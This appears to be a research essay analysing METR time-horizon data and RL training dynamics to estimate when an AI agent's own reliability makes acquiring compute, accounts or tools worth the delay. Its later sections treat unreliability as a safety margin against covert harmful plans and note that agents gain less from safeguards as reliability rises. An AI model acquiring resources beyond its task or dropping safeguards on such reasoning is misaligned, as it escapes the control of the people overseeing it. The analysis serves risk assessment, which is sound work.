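Earlier research on impatience used the same mathematics. A constant hazard rate justifies exponential discounting only if the rate is known. People and many animals instead discount hyperbolically: a reward's value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, Sozou showed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting can be correct for someone who faces a constant hazard rate but doesn't know what it is.

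In the simplest case, low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, and the probability density of a rate λ is (1/c) × e^(−λ/c), where c is the average rate. The chance of surviving to t at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

∫ (1/c) × e^(−λ/c) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/c) / (1/c + t) = 1/(1 + ct)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The result is the standard hyperbolic discount curve. It is also METR's curve with β equal to 1 and c equal to 1/h_a. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of almost exactly 1, so its results look like those of an agent that faces constant hazard rates averaging one failure per 59 minutes but varying widely between tasks. In such a mix, the easiest tenth of tasks would have half-lives above six hours and the hardest tenth below 18 minutes.

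Hyperbolic discounting can change which of two payoffs is better when both are delayed by the same amount. Suppose an agent with this discount curve can have a payoff of 1 now or 1.5 after 40 minutes. The later payoff is worth 1.5 × 59/99, or 0.89, so the agent should take the earlier one. If both payoffs are two hours further off, the earlier is worth 0.33 and the later 0.40, so the agent should plan to wait for the later one. With a known half-life of 59 minutes, it should take the earlier payoff in both cases.

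People who discount this way often change their minds as the earlier reward approaches. An agent that is uncertain about its hazard rate has no reason to change its mind, because having lasted two hours is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones. Its chance of lasting another 40 minutes has risen from 60% to 82%, so waiting is still the better choice. This evidence applies only to the current task, so on a new task of unknown difficulty, the agent's chance of lasting the first 40 minutes is 60% again.

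Fedus and colleagues extended Sozou's result to reinforcement learning. They proved that if an agent's hazard rate is drawn from Sozou's distribution at the start of each attempt, the agent values every policy exactly as a perfectly reliable agent with hyperbolic discounting would. In their Pathworld environment, where longer paths lead to larger rewards, they drew hazard rates with an average of 0.05 per step. If the rate were always 0.05, path 3, which takes nine steps, would be best. With random rates, paths 4 and 5, which take 16 and 25 steps, are equally good and better than path 3. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes longer waits more worthwhile, even though the average rate is the same.

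An agent that discounted hyperbolically estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.57 for agents with a single discount factor. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.975 still identified the best path, and the hyperbolic agent's advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers drew the hazard rates from a uniform distribution with the same average. On 19 Atari games, acting on hyperbolic rather than exponential values made no significant difference. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help most where the hazard rate is uncertain and the agent has to choose between small early rewards and large late ones.

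### From separate tasks to a single run

METR's data don't show how far an agent got before it failed. Each task has one length, and each attempt ends in a pass or a fail. Treating the results as survival within a run therefore assumes that a short task is like the start of a longer one. Zhao's repeated-run test makes the same assumption, and METR's data can't show whether it holds.

An agent can also fail a task without breaking down. If it works to the end but submits a program with one serious bug, it fails the task, but any compute it obtained early was useful to it throughout. If it earned running reward, METR's success rate would understate how long it survived and exaggerate the discount. The success rate is the right measure for all-or-nothing tasks, but on those tasks the level of reliability often makes no difference to whether an acquisition is worthwhile. The discount matters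 most on tasks with running reward, and METR's horizons don't measure success on tasks of that kind.

METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. It would also count the job in the file-conversion example as many short tasks if the files were independent of one another. The agent might then work far beyond its 50% horizon, continuing despite an occasional bad conversion. The 50% horizon is a better guide to work such as debugging a complex system, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

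Some kinds of work may not fit the model. According to the January note, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and an AI model's success rate on them, although higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours. Where success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, task results give no basis for a discount that grows with delay.

### How uncertain the numbers are

METR's estimates have wide margins of error. It estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The longest delay worth accepting for a doubled payoff could lie anywhere in that range.

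Another problem is that METR doesn't estimate the 80% horizon separately from the 50% horizon. Both depend on the same two parameters, so an agent that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because its curve becomes flatter. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, because a steep curve would make even a few failures on tasks of a few seconds extremely unlikely.

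Barry tested how much this mattered for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. When he counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours. The two-horizon formula would then give a k of about 0.75 instead of 0.49. Some of the apparent fall in the hazard rate may therefore come from occasional lapses on trivial tasks, which are weak evidence of how risk changes during a long task.

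He also tried other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If the 80% horizon is really twice as long, an agent can accept twice the delay for a benefit 25% larger. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave all models the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so it can't be used to tell whether one agent's hazard rate falls faster than another's.

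Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR has no successful timing, it uses the researchers' estimates, and he estimated that 80% of those were within a factor of four. These errors make success appear to fall more gradually with task length than it really does. His very tentative correction would raise 80% horizons by about 20% and lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%. Both changes would bring k closer to 1.

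Researchers disagree about how to treat variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of success on a 21-minute task of average difficulty for its length. But its average success across all tasks of a given length reached 80% only at 0.8 minutes, because the hardest tasks pulled the average down. The 0.8-minute figure would be the relevant one for an agent that knows only its task's length. METR's own estimate was 15 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve already comes closer to measuring average success, because they fit it to all the tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the human time estimates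 as real differences in difficulty.

Fithian questions whether difficulty rises steadily with human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, though difficulty does rise steadily outside that range. An agent would then lose little by extending a delay from two minutes to 30, but would lose more than a smooth curve implies by extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the range where difficulty barely rises, so a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. Fithian's curves, which allow for this range, predicted unseen results better than a straight-line version of METR's model on all 12 measures, though the improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

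A curve that fits well in the middle of the range may still fit poorly at the ends. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested models on mathematical programming puzzles and found that an exponential curve and METR's logistic curve ranked them in much the same way. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the results, not as an account of how a model's reasoning fails.

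The choice of curve matters much more at high success rates. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull fit as under METR's curve, and that the data don't show which curve is right. The 99% horizon is the longest delay worth accepting for a benefit 1% larger, so the value of small, quick acquisitions depends on it. METR has about 230 tasks in total, but according to the January note, measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored.

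## How rising reliability changes the calculation

The strongest models had a 50% horizon of a few minutes in early 2023 and about half a day three years later. The table gives each model's two horizons, which are also the longest delays it should accept for a 25% gain and for a doubling.

| Model | Released | 80% horizon: longest delay for a 25% gain | 50% horizon: longest delay for a doubling | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
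| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1 minute | 4 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 70 minutes | about 12 hours | 10 |

The delays are in human working time. GPT-4's 50% horizon comes from Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, and its 80% horizon is based on the assumption that its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The o3 figures are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's original task suite, while the one for Opus 4.6 comes from a larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, so small differences between rows mean little.

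The most recent figures are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. The interval is wide partly because METR's suite had few tasks the model couldn't do. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) released the larger suite, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

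### The speed of the trend

METR's original data showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little more than tripling each year. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months across METR's old and new task suites, or roughly tenfold growth each year. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than those in the old suite.

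Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by December with a seven-month doubling time, and about 80 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The update also includes more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics,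 and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Some acquisitions are easy to check, such as getting a script to run, but the main trend may be a poor guide to how reliably agents manage those that depend on judgment, such as deciding which of several data sources is worth an afternoon's work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the end of November, tested how much the trend depends on METR's human times, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people who attempted a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

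At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. An error of that size would greatly change the delay that a particular model should accept, but only slightly change the date at which models in general should accept a given delay. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend itself. Their times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so horizons would have grown even faster than METR's figures suggest.

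### Modest gains and large ones

In about a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the longest delay worth accepting for a doubled payoff grew twelvefold. The longest delay for a 25% gain grew less than fivefold. The delay for a 10% gain, also from METR's curve, grew only two and a half times, from 6 minutes to 15. Agents became much better at tasks that take hours but still sometimes failed at tasks that take minutes, and those failures on short tasks rule out waiting for a small gain.

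The same curve shows how much larger a delayed payoff has to be for each model:

| Delay | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 17% larger | 12% larger | 8% larger |
| 2 hours | 205% larger | 90% larger | 34% larger |
| 8 hours | 835% larger | 278% larger | 79% larger |

In a year, the required gain fell by about nine-tenths for an eight-hour delay but only by half for a ten-minute delay. A two-hour acquisition that doubles the payoff became worthwhile with GPT-5, while one that raises it by 25% was still not worthwhile with Opus 4.6. If this pattern continues, unreliability will keep discouraging modest improvements, such as a slightly faster machine, long after it has stopped discouraging large ones.

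The pattern may not be real, though. METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar. Lapses on trivial tasks could also explain most of the apparent gap, because Barry's adjustment for them brings the ratio for Opus 4.6 down to a little over four, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Whether those lapses should count depends on the acquisition. An agent has good reason to worry about them if the acquisition involves many trivial actions, such as filling in forms.

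### Success rates in real work

METR's tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Some of the best evidence on ordinary work comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 estimated how often its researchers' agents finish assigned tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

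Those four percentages are enough for a rough comparison with METR's horizons. If the midpoints of the two bands are taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric means), METR's formula gives these results:

| Month | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes |
| October 2026 | 16 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. METR's figures for individual models show the same divergence, but here lapses on METR's shortest tasks can't be the cause. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they extend a curve fitted between two and eight hours down to a quarter of an hour.

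Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reaches a similar figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. METR hasn't measured the newest models, so Naam estimates their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

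If Naam is right, an agent doing OpenAI's research should wait no more than about 12 minutes for a payoff 25% larger, whereas reliability as measured by the benchmarks could justify waiting more than a day. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. He attributes this to how benchmarks are built, since tasks that a computer can mark tend to be more clearly defined than real work.

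Naam's addendum discusses three replies: that the Epoch index may not be the best basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data he used, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 17.5% of delegated tasks were impossible at every length, an agent would have to succeed on 97% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with the slope of Opus 4.6, that alone would make the 80% horizon 33 times shorter, enough to account for Naam's whole gap for matched models. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would fall by only about half with 17.5% of tasks impossible.

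Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks, so this shows only that a modest share would be enough. Such a share would also change what the figure means for an acquisition, because an agent that fails at an impossible task hasn't shown that it would fail when trying to obtain more compute.

The mix of tasks also complicates both the measured success rate and its growth. Researchers may have learned over the year which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. They may also have handed over harder tasks as their confidence grew, which would lower it. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of the same length. In October the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).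 An acquisition as risky as the monitoring would need to improve the payoff by 27%, and one as risky as the coding would need to quadruple it.

OpenAI's measure doesn't count a task as a success if a person had to help. But an agent that gets stuck, receives a hint and carries on keeps whatever it acquired. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports earlier OpenAI figures in which more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention. Counting those runs would more than double the success rate in that band. A supervised agent therefore has a longer future to plan for than its unassisted success rate implies.

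The standard for success makes a similar difference in tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation that gave models tasks from its staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An agent rewarded for each part it got right could have gained a lot from better tools, while one rewarded only for meeting the full standard would have gained only from tools that closed the remaining gap.

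On balance, the internal data are good evidence that agents in real work should accept shorter delays than METR's figures suggest, particularly for modest gains, but weaker evidence of how much shorter. At the 50% level, OpenAI's October data and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 differ by about a factor of five. That gap looks much smaller than Naam's ratios, although OpenAI's agents were using newer models by October.

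### Unreliability as a margin of safety

Developers already rely on their models' limits when they argue that the models are safe. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

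Limited capability includes more than unreliability, since a model might be unable to hide its actions however many attempts it had. But an unreliable agent will probably fail at a long covert plan, as it would at any long task, and if it weighs its chances, it has less reason to begin. Both effects protect people, but they come from the same unreliability, so they are not independent and will weaken together as reliability improves.

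How long such a margin lasts depends on the growth rate and on the size of the gain. Take an acquisition that would need 40 hours of expert work, and assume that agents are as reliable at it as at METR's tasks:

| Starting point | Gain from the acquisition | Doubling time | Months until the delay is worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% | payoff doubles | 3.6 months | 6 |
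| Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% | payoff doubles | 7 months | 12 |
| Opus 4.6, 70 minutes at 80% | payoff rises by 25% | 3.6 months | 18 |
| OpenAI's October data, 2 hours 13 minutes at 50% | payoff doubles | 5 months | 21 |

The months are counted from February 2026 for Opus 4.6 and from October for OpenAI's data, and even the longest period is under two years. If Naam's criticism is correct, the margin will last longer but still not be permanent. A safety case that depends on the margin needs a date for checking it again. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning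 threshold for automated AI research.

The margin also offers less protection when there are many agents. If agents attempt risky acquisitions despite a 95% chance of failure, about 50 in every 1,000 attempts will succeed. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so rare successes have many chances to occur. A discount makes an attempt less attractive to an agent that plans around its odds, but it doesn't reduce the harm if the attempt succeeds.

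### Acquisitions that gain or lose their point

More reliable agents have more reason to make acquisitions whose benefits come slowly but last. Obtaining a cloud account might take an hour of expert work and increase the eventual benefit by 25%. By METR's figures, that was a poor choice for GPT-5 and a slightly favourable one for Opus 4.6. If the acquisition has no other drawback and the agent has enough time left to use it, further gains in reliability only make it more attractive.

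Safeguards, by contrast, become less worthwhile as reliability rises. As calculated earlier, a safeguard that halves the chance of failure for a tenth of the reward is worthwhile only if the chance of failure without it is above 20%, which means only on tasks longer than the agent's 80% horizon. On a 30-minute task, such a safeguard was worthwhile for GPT-5 but not for the more reliable Opus 4.6, which would usually succeed without it.

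On all-or-nothing tasks, an acquisition with a side cost can be worthwhile for only a limited period, just as it was worthwhile for only a limited range of p in the earlier example. We can estimate the length of that period from the horizons. Suppose an acquisition takes a tenth as long as the task and halves the work, leaving the agent with 60% of the original length to get through, and has a side cost of a tenth of the reward. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, it is worthwhile on tasks between about 0.47 and 3.5 times as long as the agent's 50% horizon. For an eight-hour task, the agent's horizon has to be between about 2 hours 16 minutes and 17 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents pass through this range in ten months. If they double every seven months, agents take twenty months.

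A flatter curve can remove the range altogether. With the slope of Opus 4.6, cutting a task to 60% of its length never adds more than 8 percentage points to the chance of success, so the acquisition is never worth a tenth of the reward. If the curve is flat because some tasks are too hard for the agent, shortening a task barely helps, and the agent would do better to acquire something that makes hard tasks easier.

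All of this holds for a task of fixed length, but people give better agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If the typical task grows as fast as the horizon, agents never reach the point where the task would succeed anyway. An acquisition that takes a tenth of the task's time stays worthwhile, and that tenth grows from 48 minutes on an eight-hour task to eight hours on an 80-hour one.

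Cotra suggests that horizons may matter less once tasks become very long. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split between several people, but most months-long projects consist of pieces that different people can do. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, manager agents might divide up projects of any size and hand the pieces to others. One failure would then ruin a piece of the project and leave the rest intact, along with any accounts, tools or compute the project had acquired. The discount on those acquisitions would depend on the chance that the whole project collapses, which could be far lower than the chance that a given agent fails. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months, but she thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

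## How the discount could reach an agent's behaviour

The calculations above show when an acquisition would raise an agent's expected return. They predict what the agent does only if its behaviour tracks expected return, which was the fourth premise of the argument. Training or deliberate planning might make its behaviour do so. But an agent might instead prepare for a job the way people do, and then its own reliability would make no difference.

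### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning can produce a discount even if the agent never estimates its own reliability. If runs that begin with an acquisition tend to fail before the agent benefits from it, those runs score worse, and the agent learns to acquire less.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, runs the agent several times on the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, usually divides by the standard deviation, and credits the result to every action in the run. If one run in a group of eight succeeds, each of its actions gets about +2.6, and each action in the other seven gets about −0.4, whether or not it affected the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, notes that agents' runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns, so one wrong tool call at turn 3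 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. The effect of an early acquisition therefore shows only in the average over many runs.

If every run in a group fails, or every run succeeds, each reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states that G independent runs that each succeed with probability P all fail with probability (1 − P)^G and all succeed with probability P^G.

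The earlier all-or-nothing example, in which a 10-step acquisition cut a 100-step task to 60 steps, shows how much this matters. The chance of success is P₁ = p^100 without it and P₂ = p^60 with it, where p is the chance of surviving a step. The number of runs of each kind needed for the difference to reach two standard errors is

n = 4 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₂ − P₁)²

The last column of the table assumes groups of eight, with four runs of each kind.

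| Chance of surviving each step, p | Runs needed of each kind | Groups that teach nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | about 2,300 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 124 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 59 | 1% |
| 0.999 | about 410 | 53% |

At p = 0.9, the acquisition makes success 68 times as likely, but almost every run still fails. At p = 0.999, almost every run succeeds even without it. The benefit is easiest to detect near p = 0.98, where about 48 runs with the acquisition and 48 without it are enough. Unreliability therefore makes the benefit both smaller and harder to detect, so an unreliable agent may never learn to make this acquisition, even though it is the better choice at every level of reliability.

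Training can add up weak evidence over many updates and similar tasks, even if the difference never reaches two standard errors in any one of them. The few successes also favour acquiring first. At p = 0.95, if half the runs acquire first, 89% of the successes come from those runs. But an agent may rarely try the acquisition. If it does so in one run in 100, reaching two standard errors takes about 3,000 runs in total at p = 0.99, and about 11,000 at p = 0.95.

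Experiments confirm that groups with no successes hold training back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared versions of GRPO during training and found a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. In *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), GRPO's success rate fell from 85% to 41% as the task horizon rose from 5 to 15. PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, did best on the shortest tasks but became ineffective on the longest when reward came only at the end.

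Some remedies would help an agent learn about early acquisitions more than others. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a reference solution so that it succeeds more often. This can teach the model the later steps, but not whether to acquire something during the steps it was given. *ProCredit* reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards progress. Among groups where every run failed, this revealed differences between runs that the model could learn from in 55% of groups for its smallest model and 39% for the next size up. An acquisition that passes no check earns no progress reward itself, but gets credit for the progress that follows.

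### Discount factors in current training

Developers can also build a discount into training directly, but most published methods for language models don't. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with γ = 1 and reward only at the end. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, point out that applying GRPO to whole interactions fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a lower γ is impractical when reward comes only at the end, because it shrinks the training signal exponentially. At γ = 0.95 per turn, a success 100 turns away counts for 0.6% of its full value.

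There are exceptions. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi Researcher*, an agent that searches for information, with the reward for step i of a successful T-step run multiplied by γ^(T − i), to encourage shorter runs. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts rewards turn by turn.

These discounts change behaviour. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, lower values of γ led it to use fewer turns, approaching the efficiency of binary search. In ProCredit's experiments, γ = 0.95 made runs 9% and 20% shorter than GRPO's at the two smaller model sizes. But raising γ to 1 improved task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points at the three sizes, because discounting had removed steps that the harder tasks required. A γ of 0.95 halves the value of a payoff every 13.5 turns, so an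 agent that had fully adopted this discount would choose a payoff now over twice as much 14 turns later, even if it never failed.

With γ = 1, delay alone doesn't reduce the return. Any discount the agent learns must come from runs that failed or reached a limit, so it reflects the agent's reliability during training, which may differ from its reliability in use. Setting γ to 1 also doesn't train an agent to value later tasks, because the return only counts rewards up to the end of the run.

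Other rewards can imitate a discount or reverse it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the company's coding model with a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, though more slowly as runs get longer. This penalty discourages acquisitions most on short tasks. By contrast, *Marathoner* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.5 for a highly valuable action late in a run, while success earns 1. None of these works describes how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their strongest models.

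### Planning around the chance of failure

An agent that plans could adjust to its reliability without further training, but only if it knew roughly how reliable it was. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. Each paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model would fail half of them. A model that judged its ability perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per offer on average.

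Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first but was accepting only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. All the models still predicted success rates above 50% after nine contracts. Their choices were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, so their poor results came mainly from poor estimates.

This is good evidence that models can act on an estimate of their own reliability, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. The instructions told the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about, and the researchers asked for an estimate with every decision. The payoff also came immediately, so the experiment didn't test waiting.

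Later studies asked about longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 software engineering tasks and let the model inspect the code first. If an agent relied on such an estimate and its hazard rate were constant, it would accept delays that were too long by a factor of ln(actual success)/ln(predicted success):

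| Model and tasks | Predicted success | Actual success | Longest delay accepted, relative to the correct one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, TBLITE | 86% | 73% | 2.1 times |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 1.8 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLITE | 80% | 42% | 3.9 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 3.3 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% | about 150 times |

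Overconfidence therefore weakens the discount by a factor of two to four for the first two models. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which would leave almost no discount.

Overconfidence makes an agent too willing to wait for later gains, but it also makes the agent less willing than it should be to protect itself against failure. The safeguard in the earlier example, which costs a tenth of the reward, is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 20%. GLM-5.2 failed 27% of the time on TBLITE, but its own estimate was about 14%, so it would wrongly decline the safeguard.

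Two other biases could offset some of this. All the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment were averse to risk, so they would tend to prefer a certain reward now to an uncertain one later. Agents also tend to overestimate how long they will take. In *AgentTime* (2026), 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too high, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. An agent that expects an acquisition to take twice as long as it does will also overestimate the risk of failing during it. But if it overestimates the remaining work by the same factor, its choice on an all-or-nothing task won't change.

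Models' estimates of their own chances of success don't reliably improve during a run. Kaddour and colleagues asked for new estimates at several points, and Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through. Its actual success rate was 27%. Its confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty partway through long research tasks were of limited use for predicting failure. An early acquisition depends mostly on the first estimate, which was too high on average in all three studies where models gave one before or near the start.

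The newest models have a similar problem when they judge finished work. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models overestimated their own scores on hidden tests by 21 points on average. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets the target that an agent's stated confidence at each step should match the probability that the whole run will succeed, given what has happened so far.

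### Habits learned from human text

Language models learn from human writing before any of this training, and people often write about backing up files, setting up tools or asking for a larger budget before they start work. Such preparation suits people, who usually keep their tools, accounts and skills when a project fails. A model that had learned to prepare in the same way would not discount for its own unreliability, so it would acquire as much at a 5% chance of failure per step as at 0.1%.

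The evidence for this is indirect, since neither study measured whether models acquire things because people do. Most models in the contract experiment became less averse to risk once they had lost more than $2, which weakly resembles how people behave when they are losing money. The running-time forecasts could also reflect a habit taken from human writing. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but the agents might have learned typical durations from text about people, who work more slowly than they do.

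### The lag between reliability and behaviour

An agent that learned to avoid an acquisition while it was unreliable may go on avoiding it after it becomes reliable. Suppose the agent acquires in a share f of its runs, and acquiring changes its average reward by d. In the simplest model of training, where a single number controls this choice, each update changes the log-odds of acquiring in proportion to

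f × (1 − f) × d

For the same gain, an agent that acquires in 1% of runs learns about 25 times more slowly than one that acquires in half of them. At the 1% rate, 92% of groups of eight runs would contain no acquiring run, so there would be nothing to compare the other runs with.

In the earlier running-reward example, a 30-step acquisition that doubled the earning rate lost about 6 points at a 3% hazard rate and gained about 34 at 1%. If training at 3% reduced f from 50% to 1%, training at 1% would return it to 50% in about a fifth as many updates, because the gain is much larger than the loss. The lag could therefore be fairly short if training continues and the agent still tries the acquisition occasionally.

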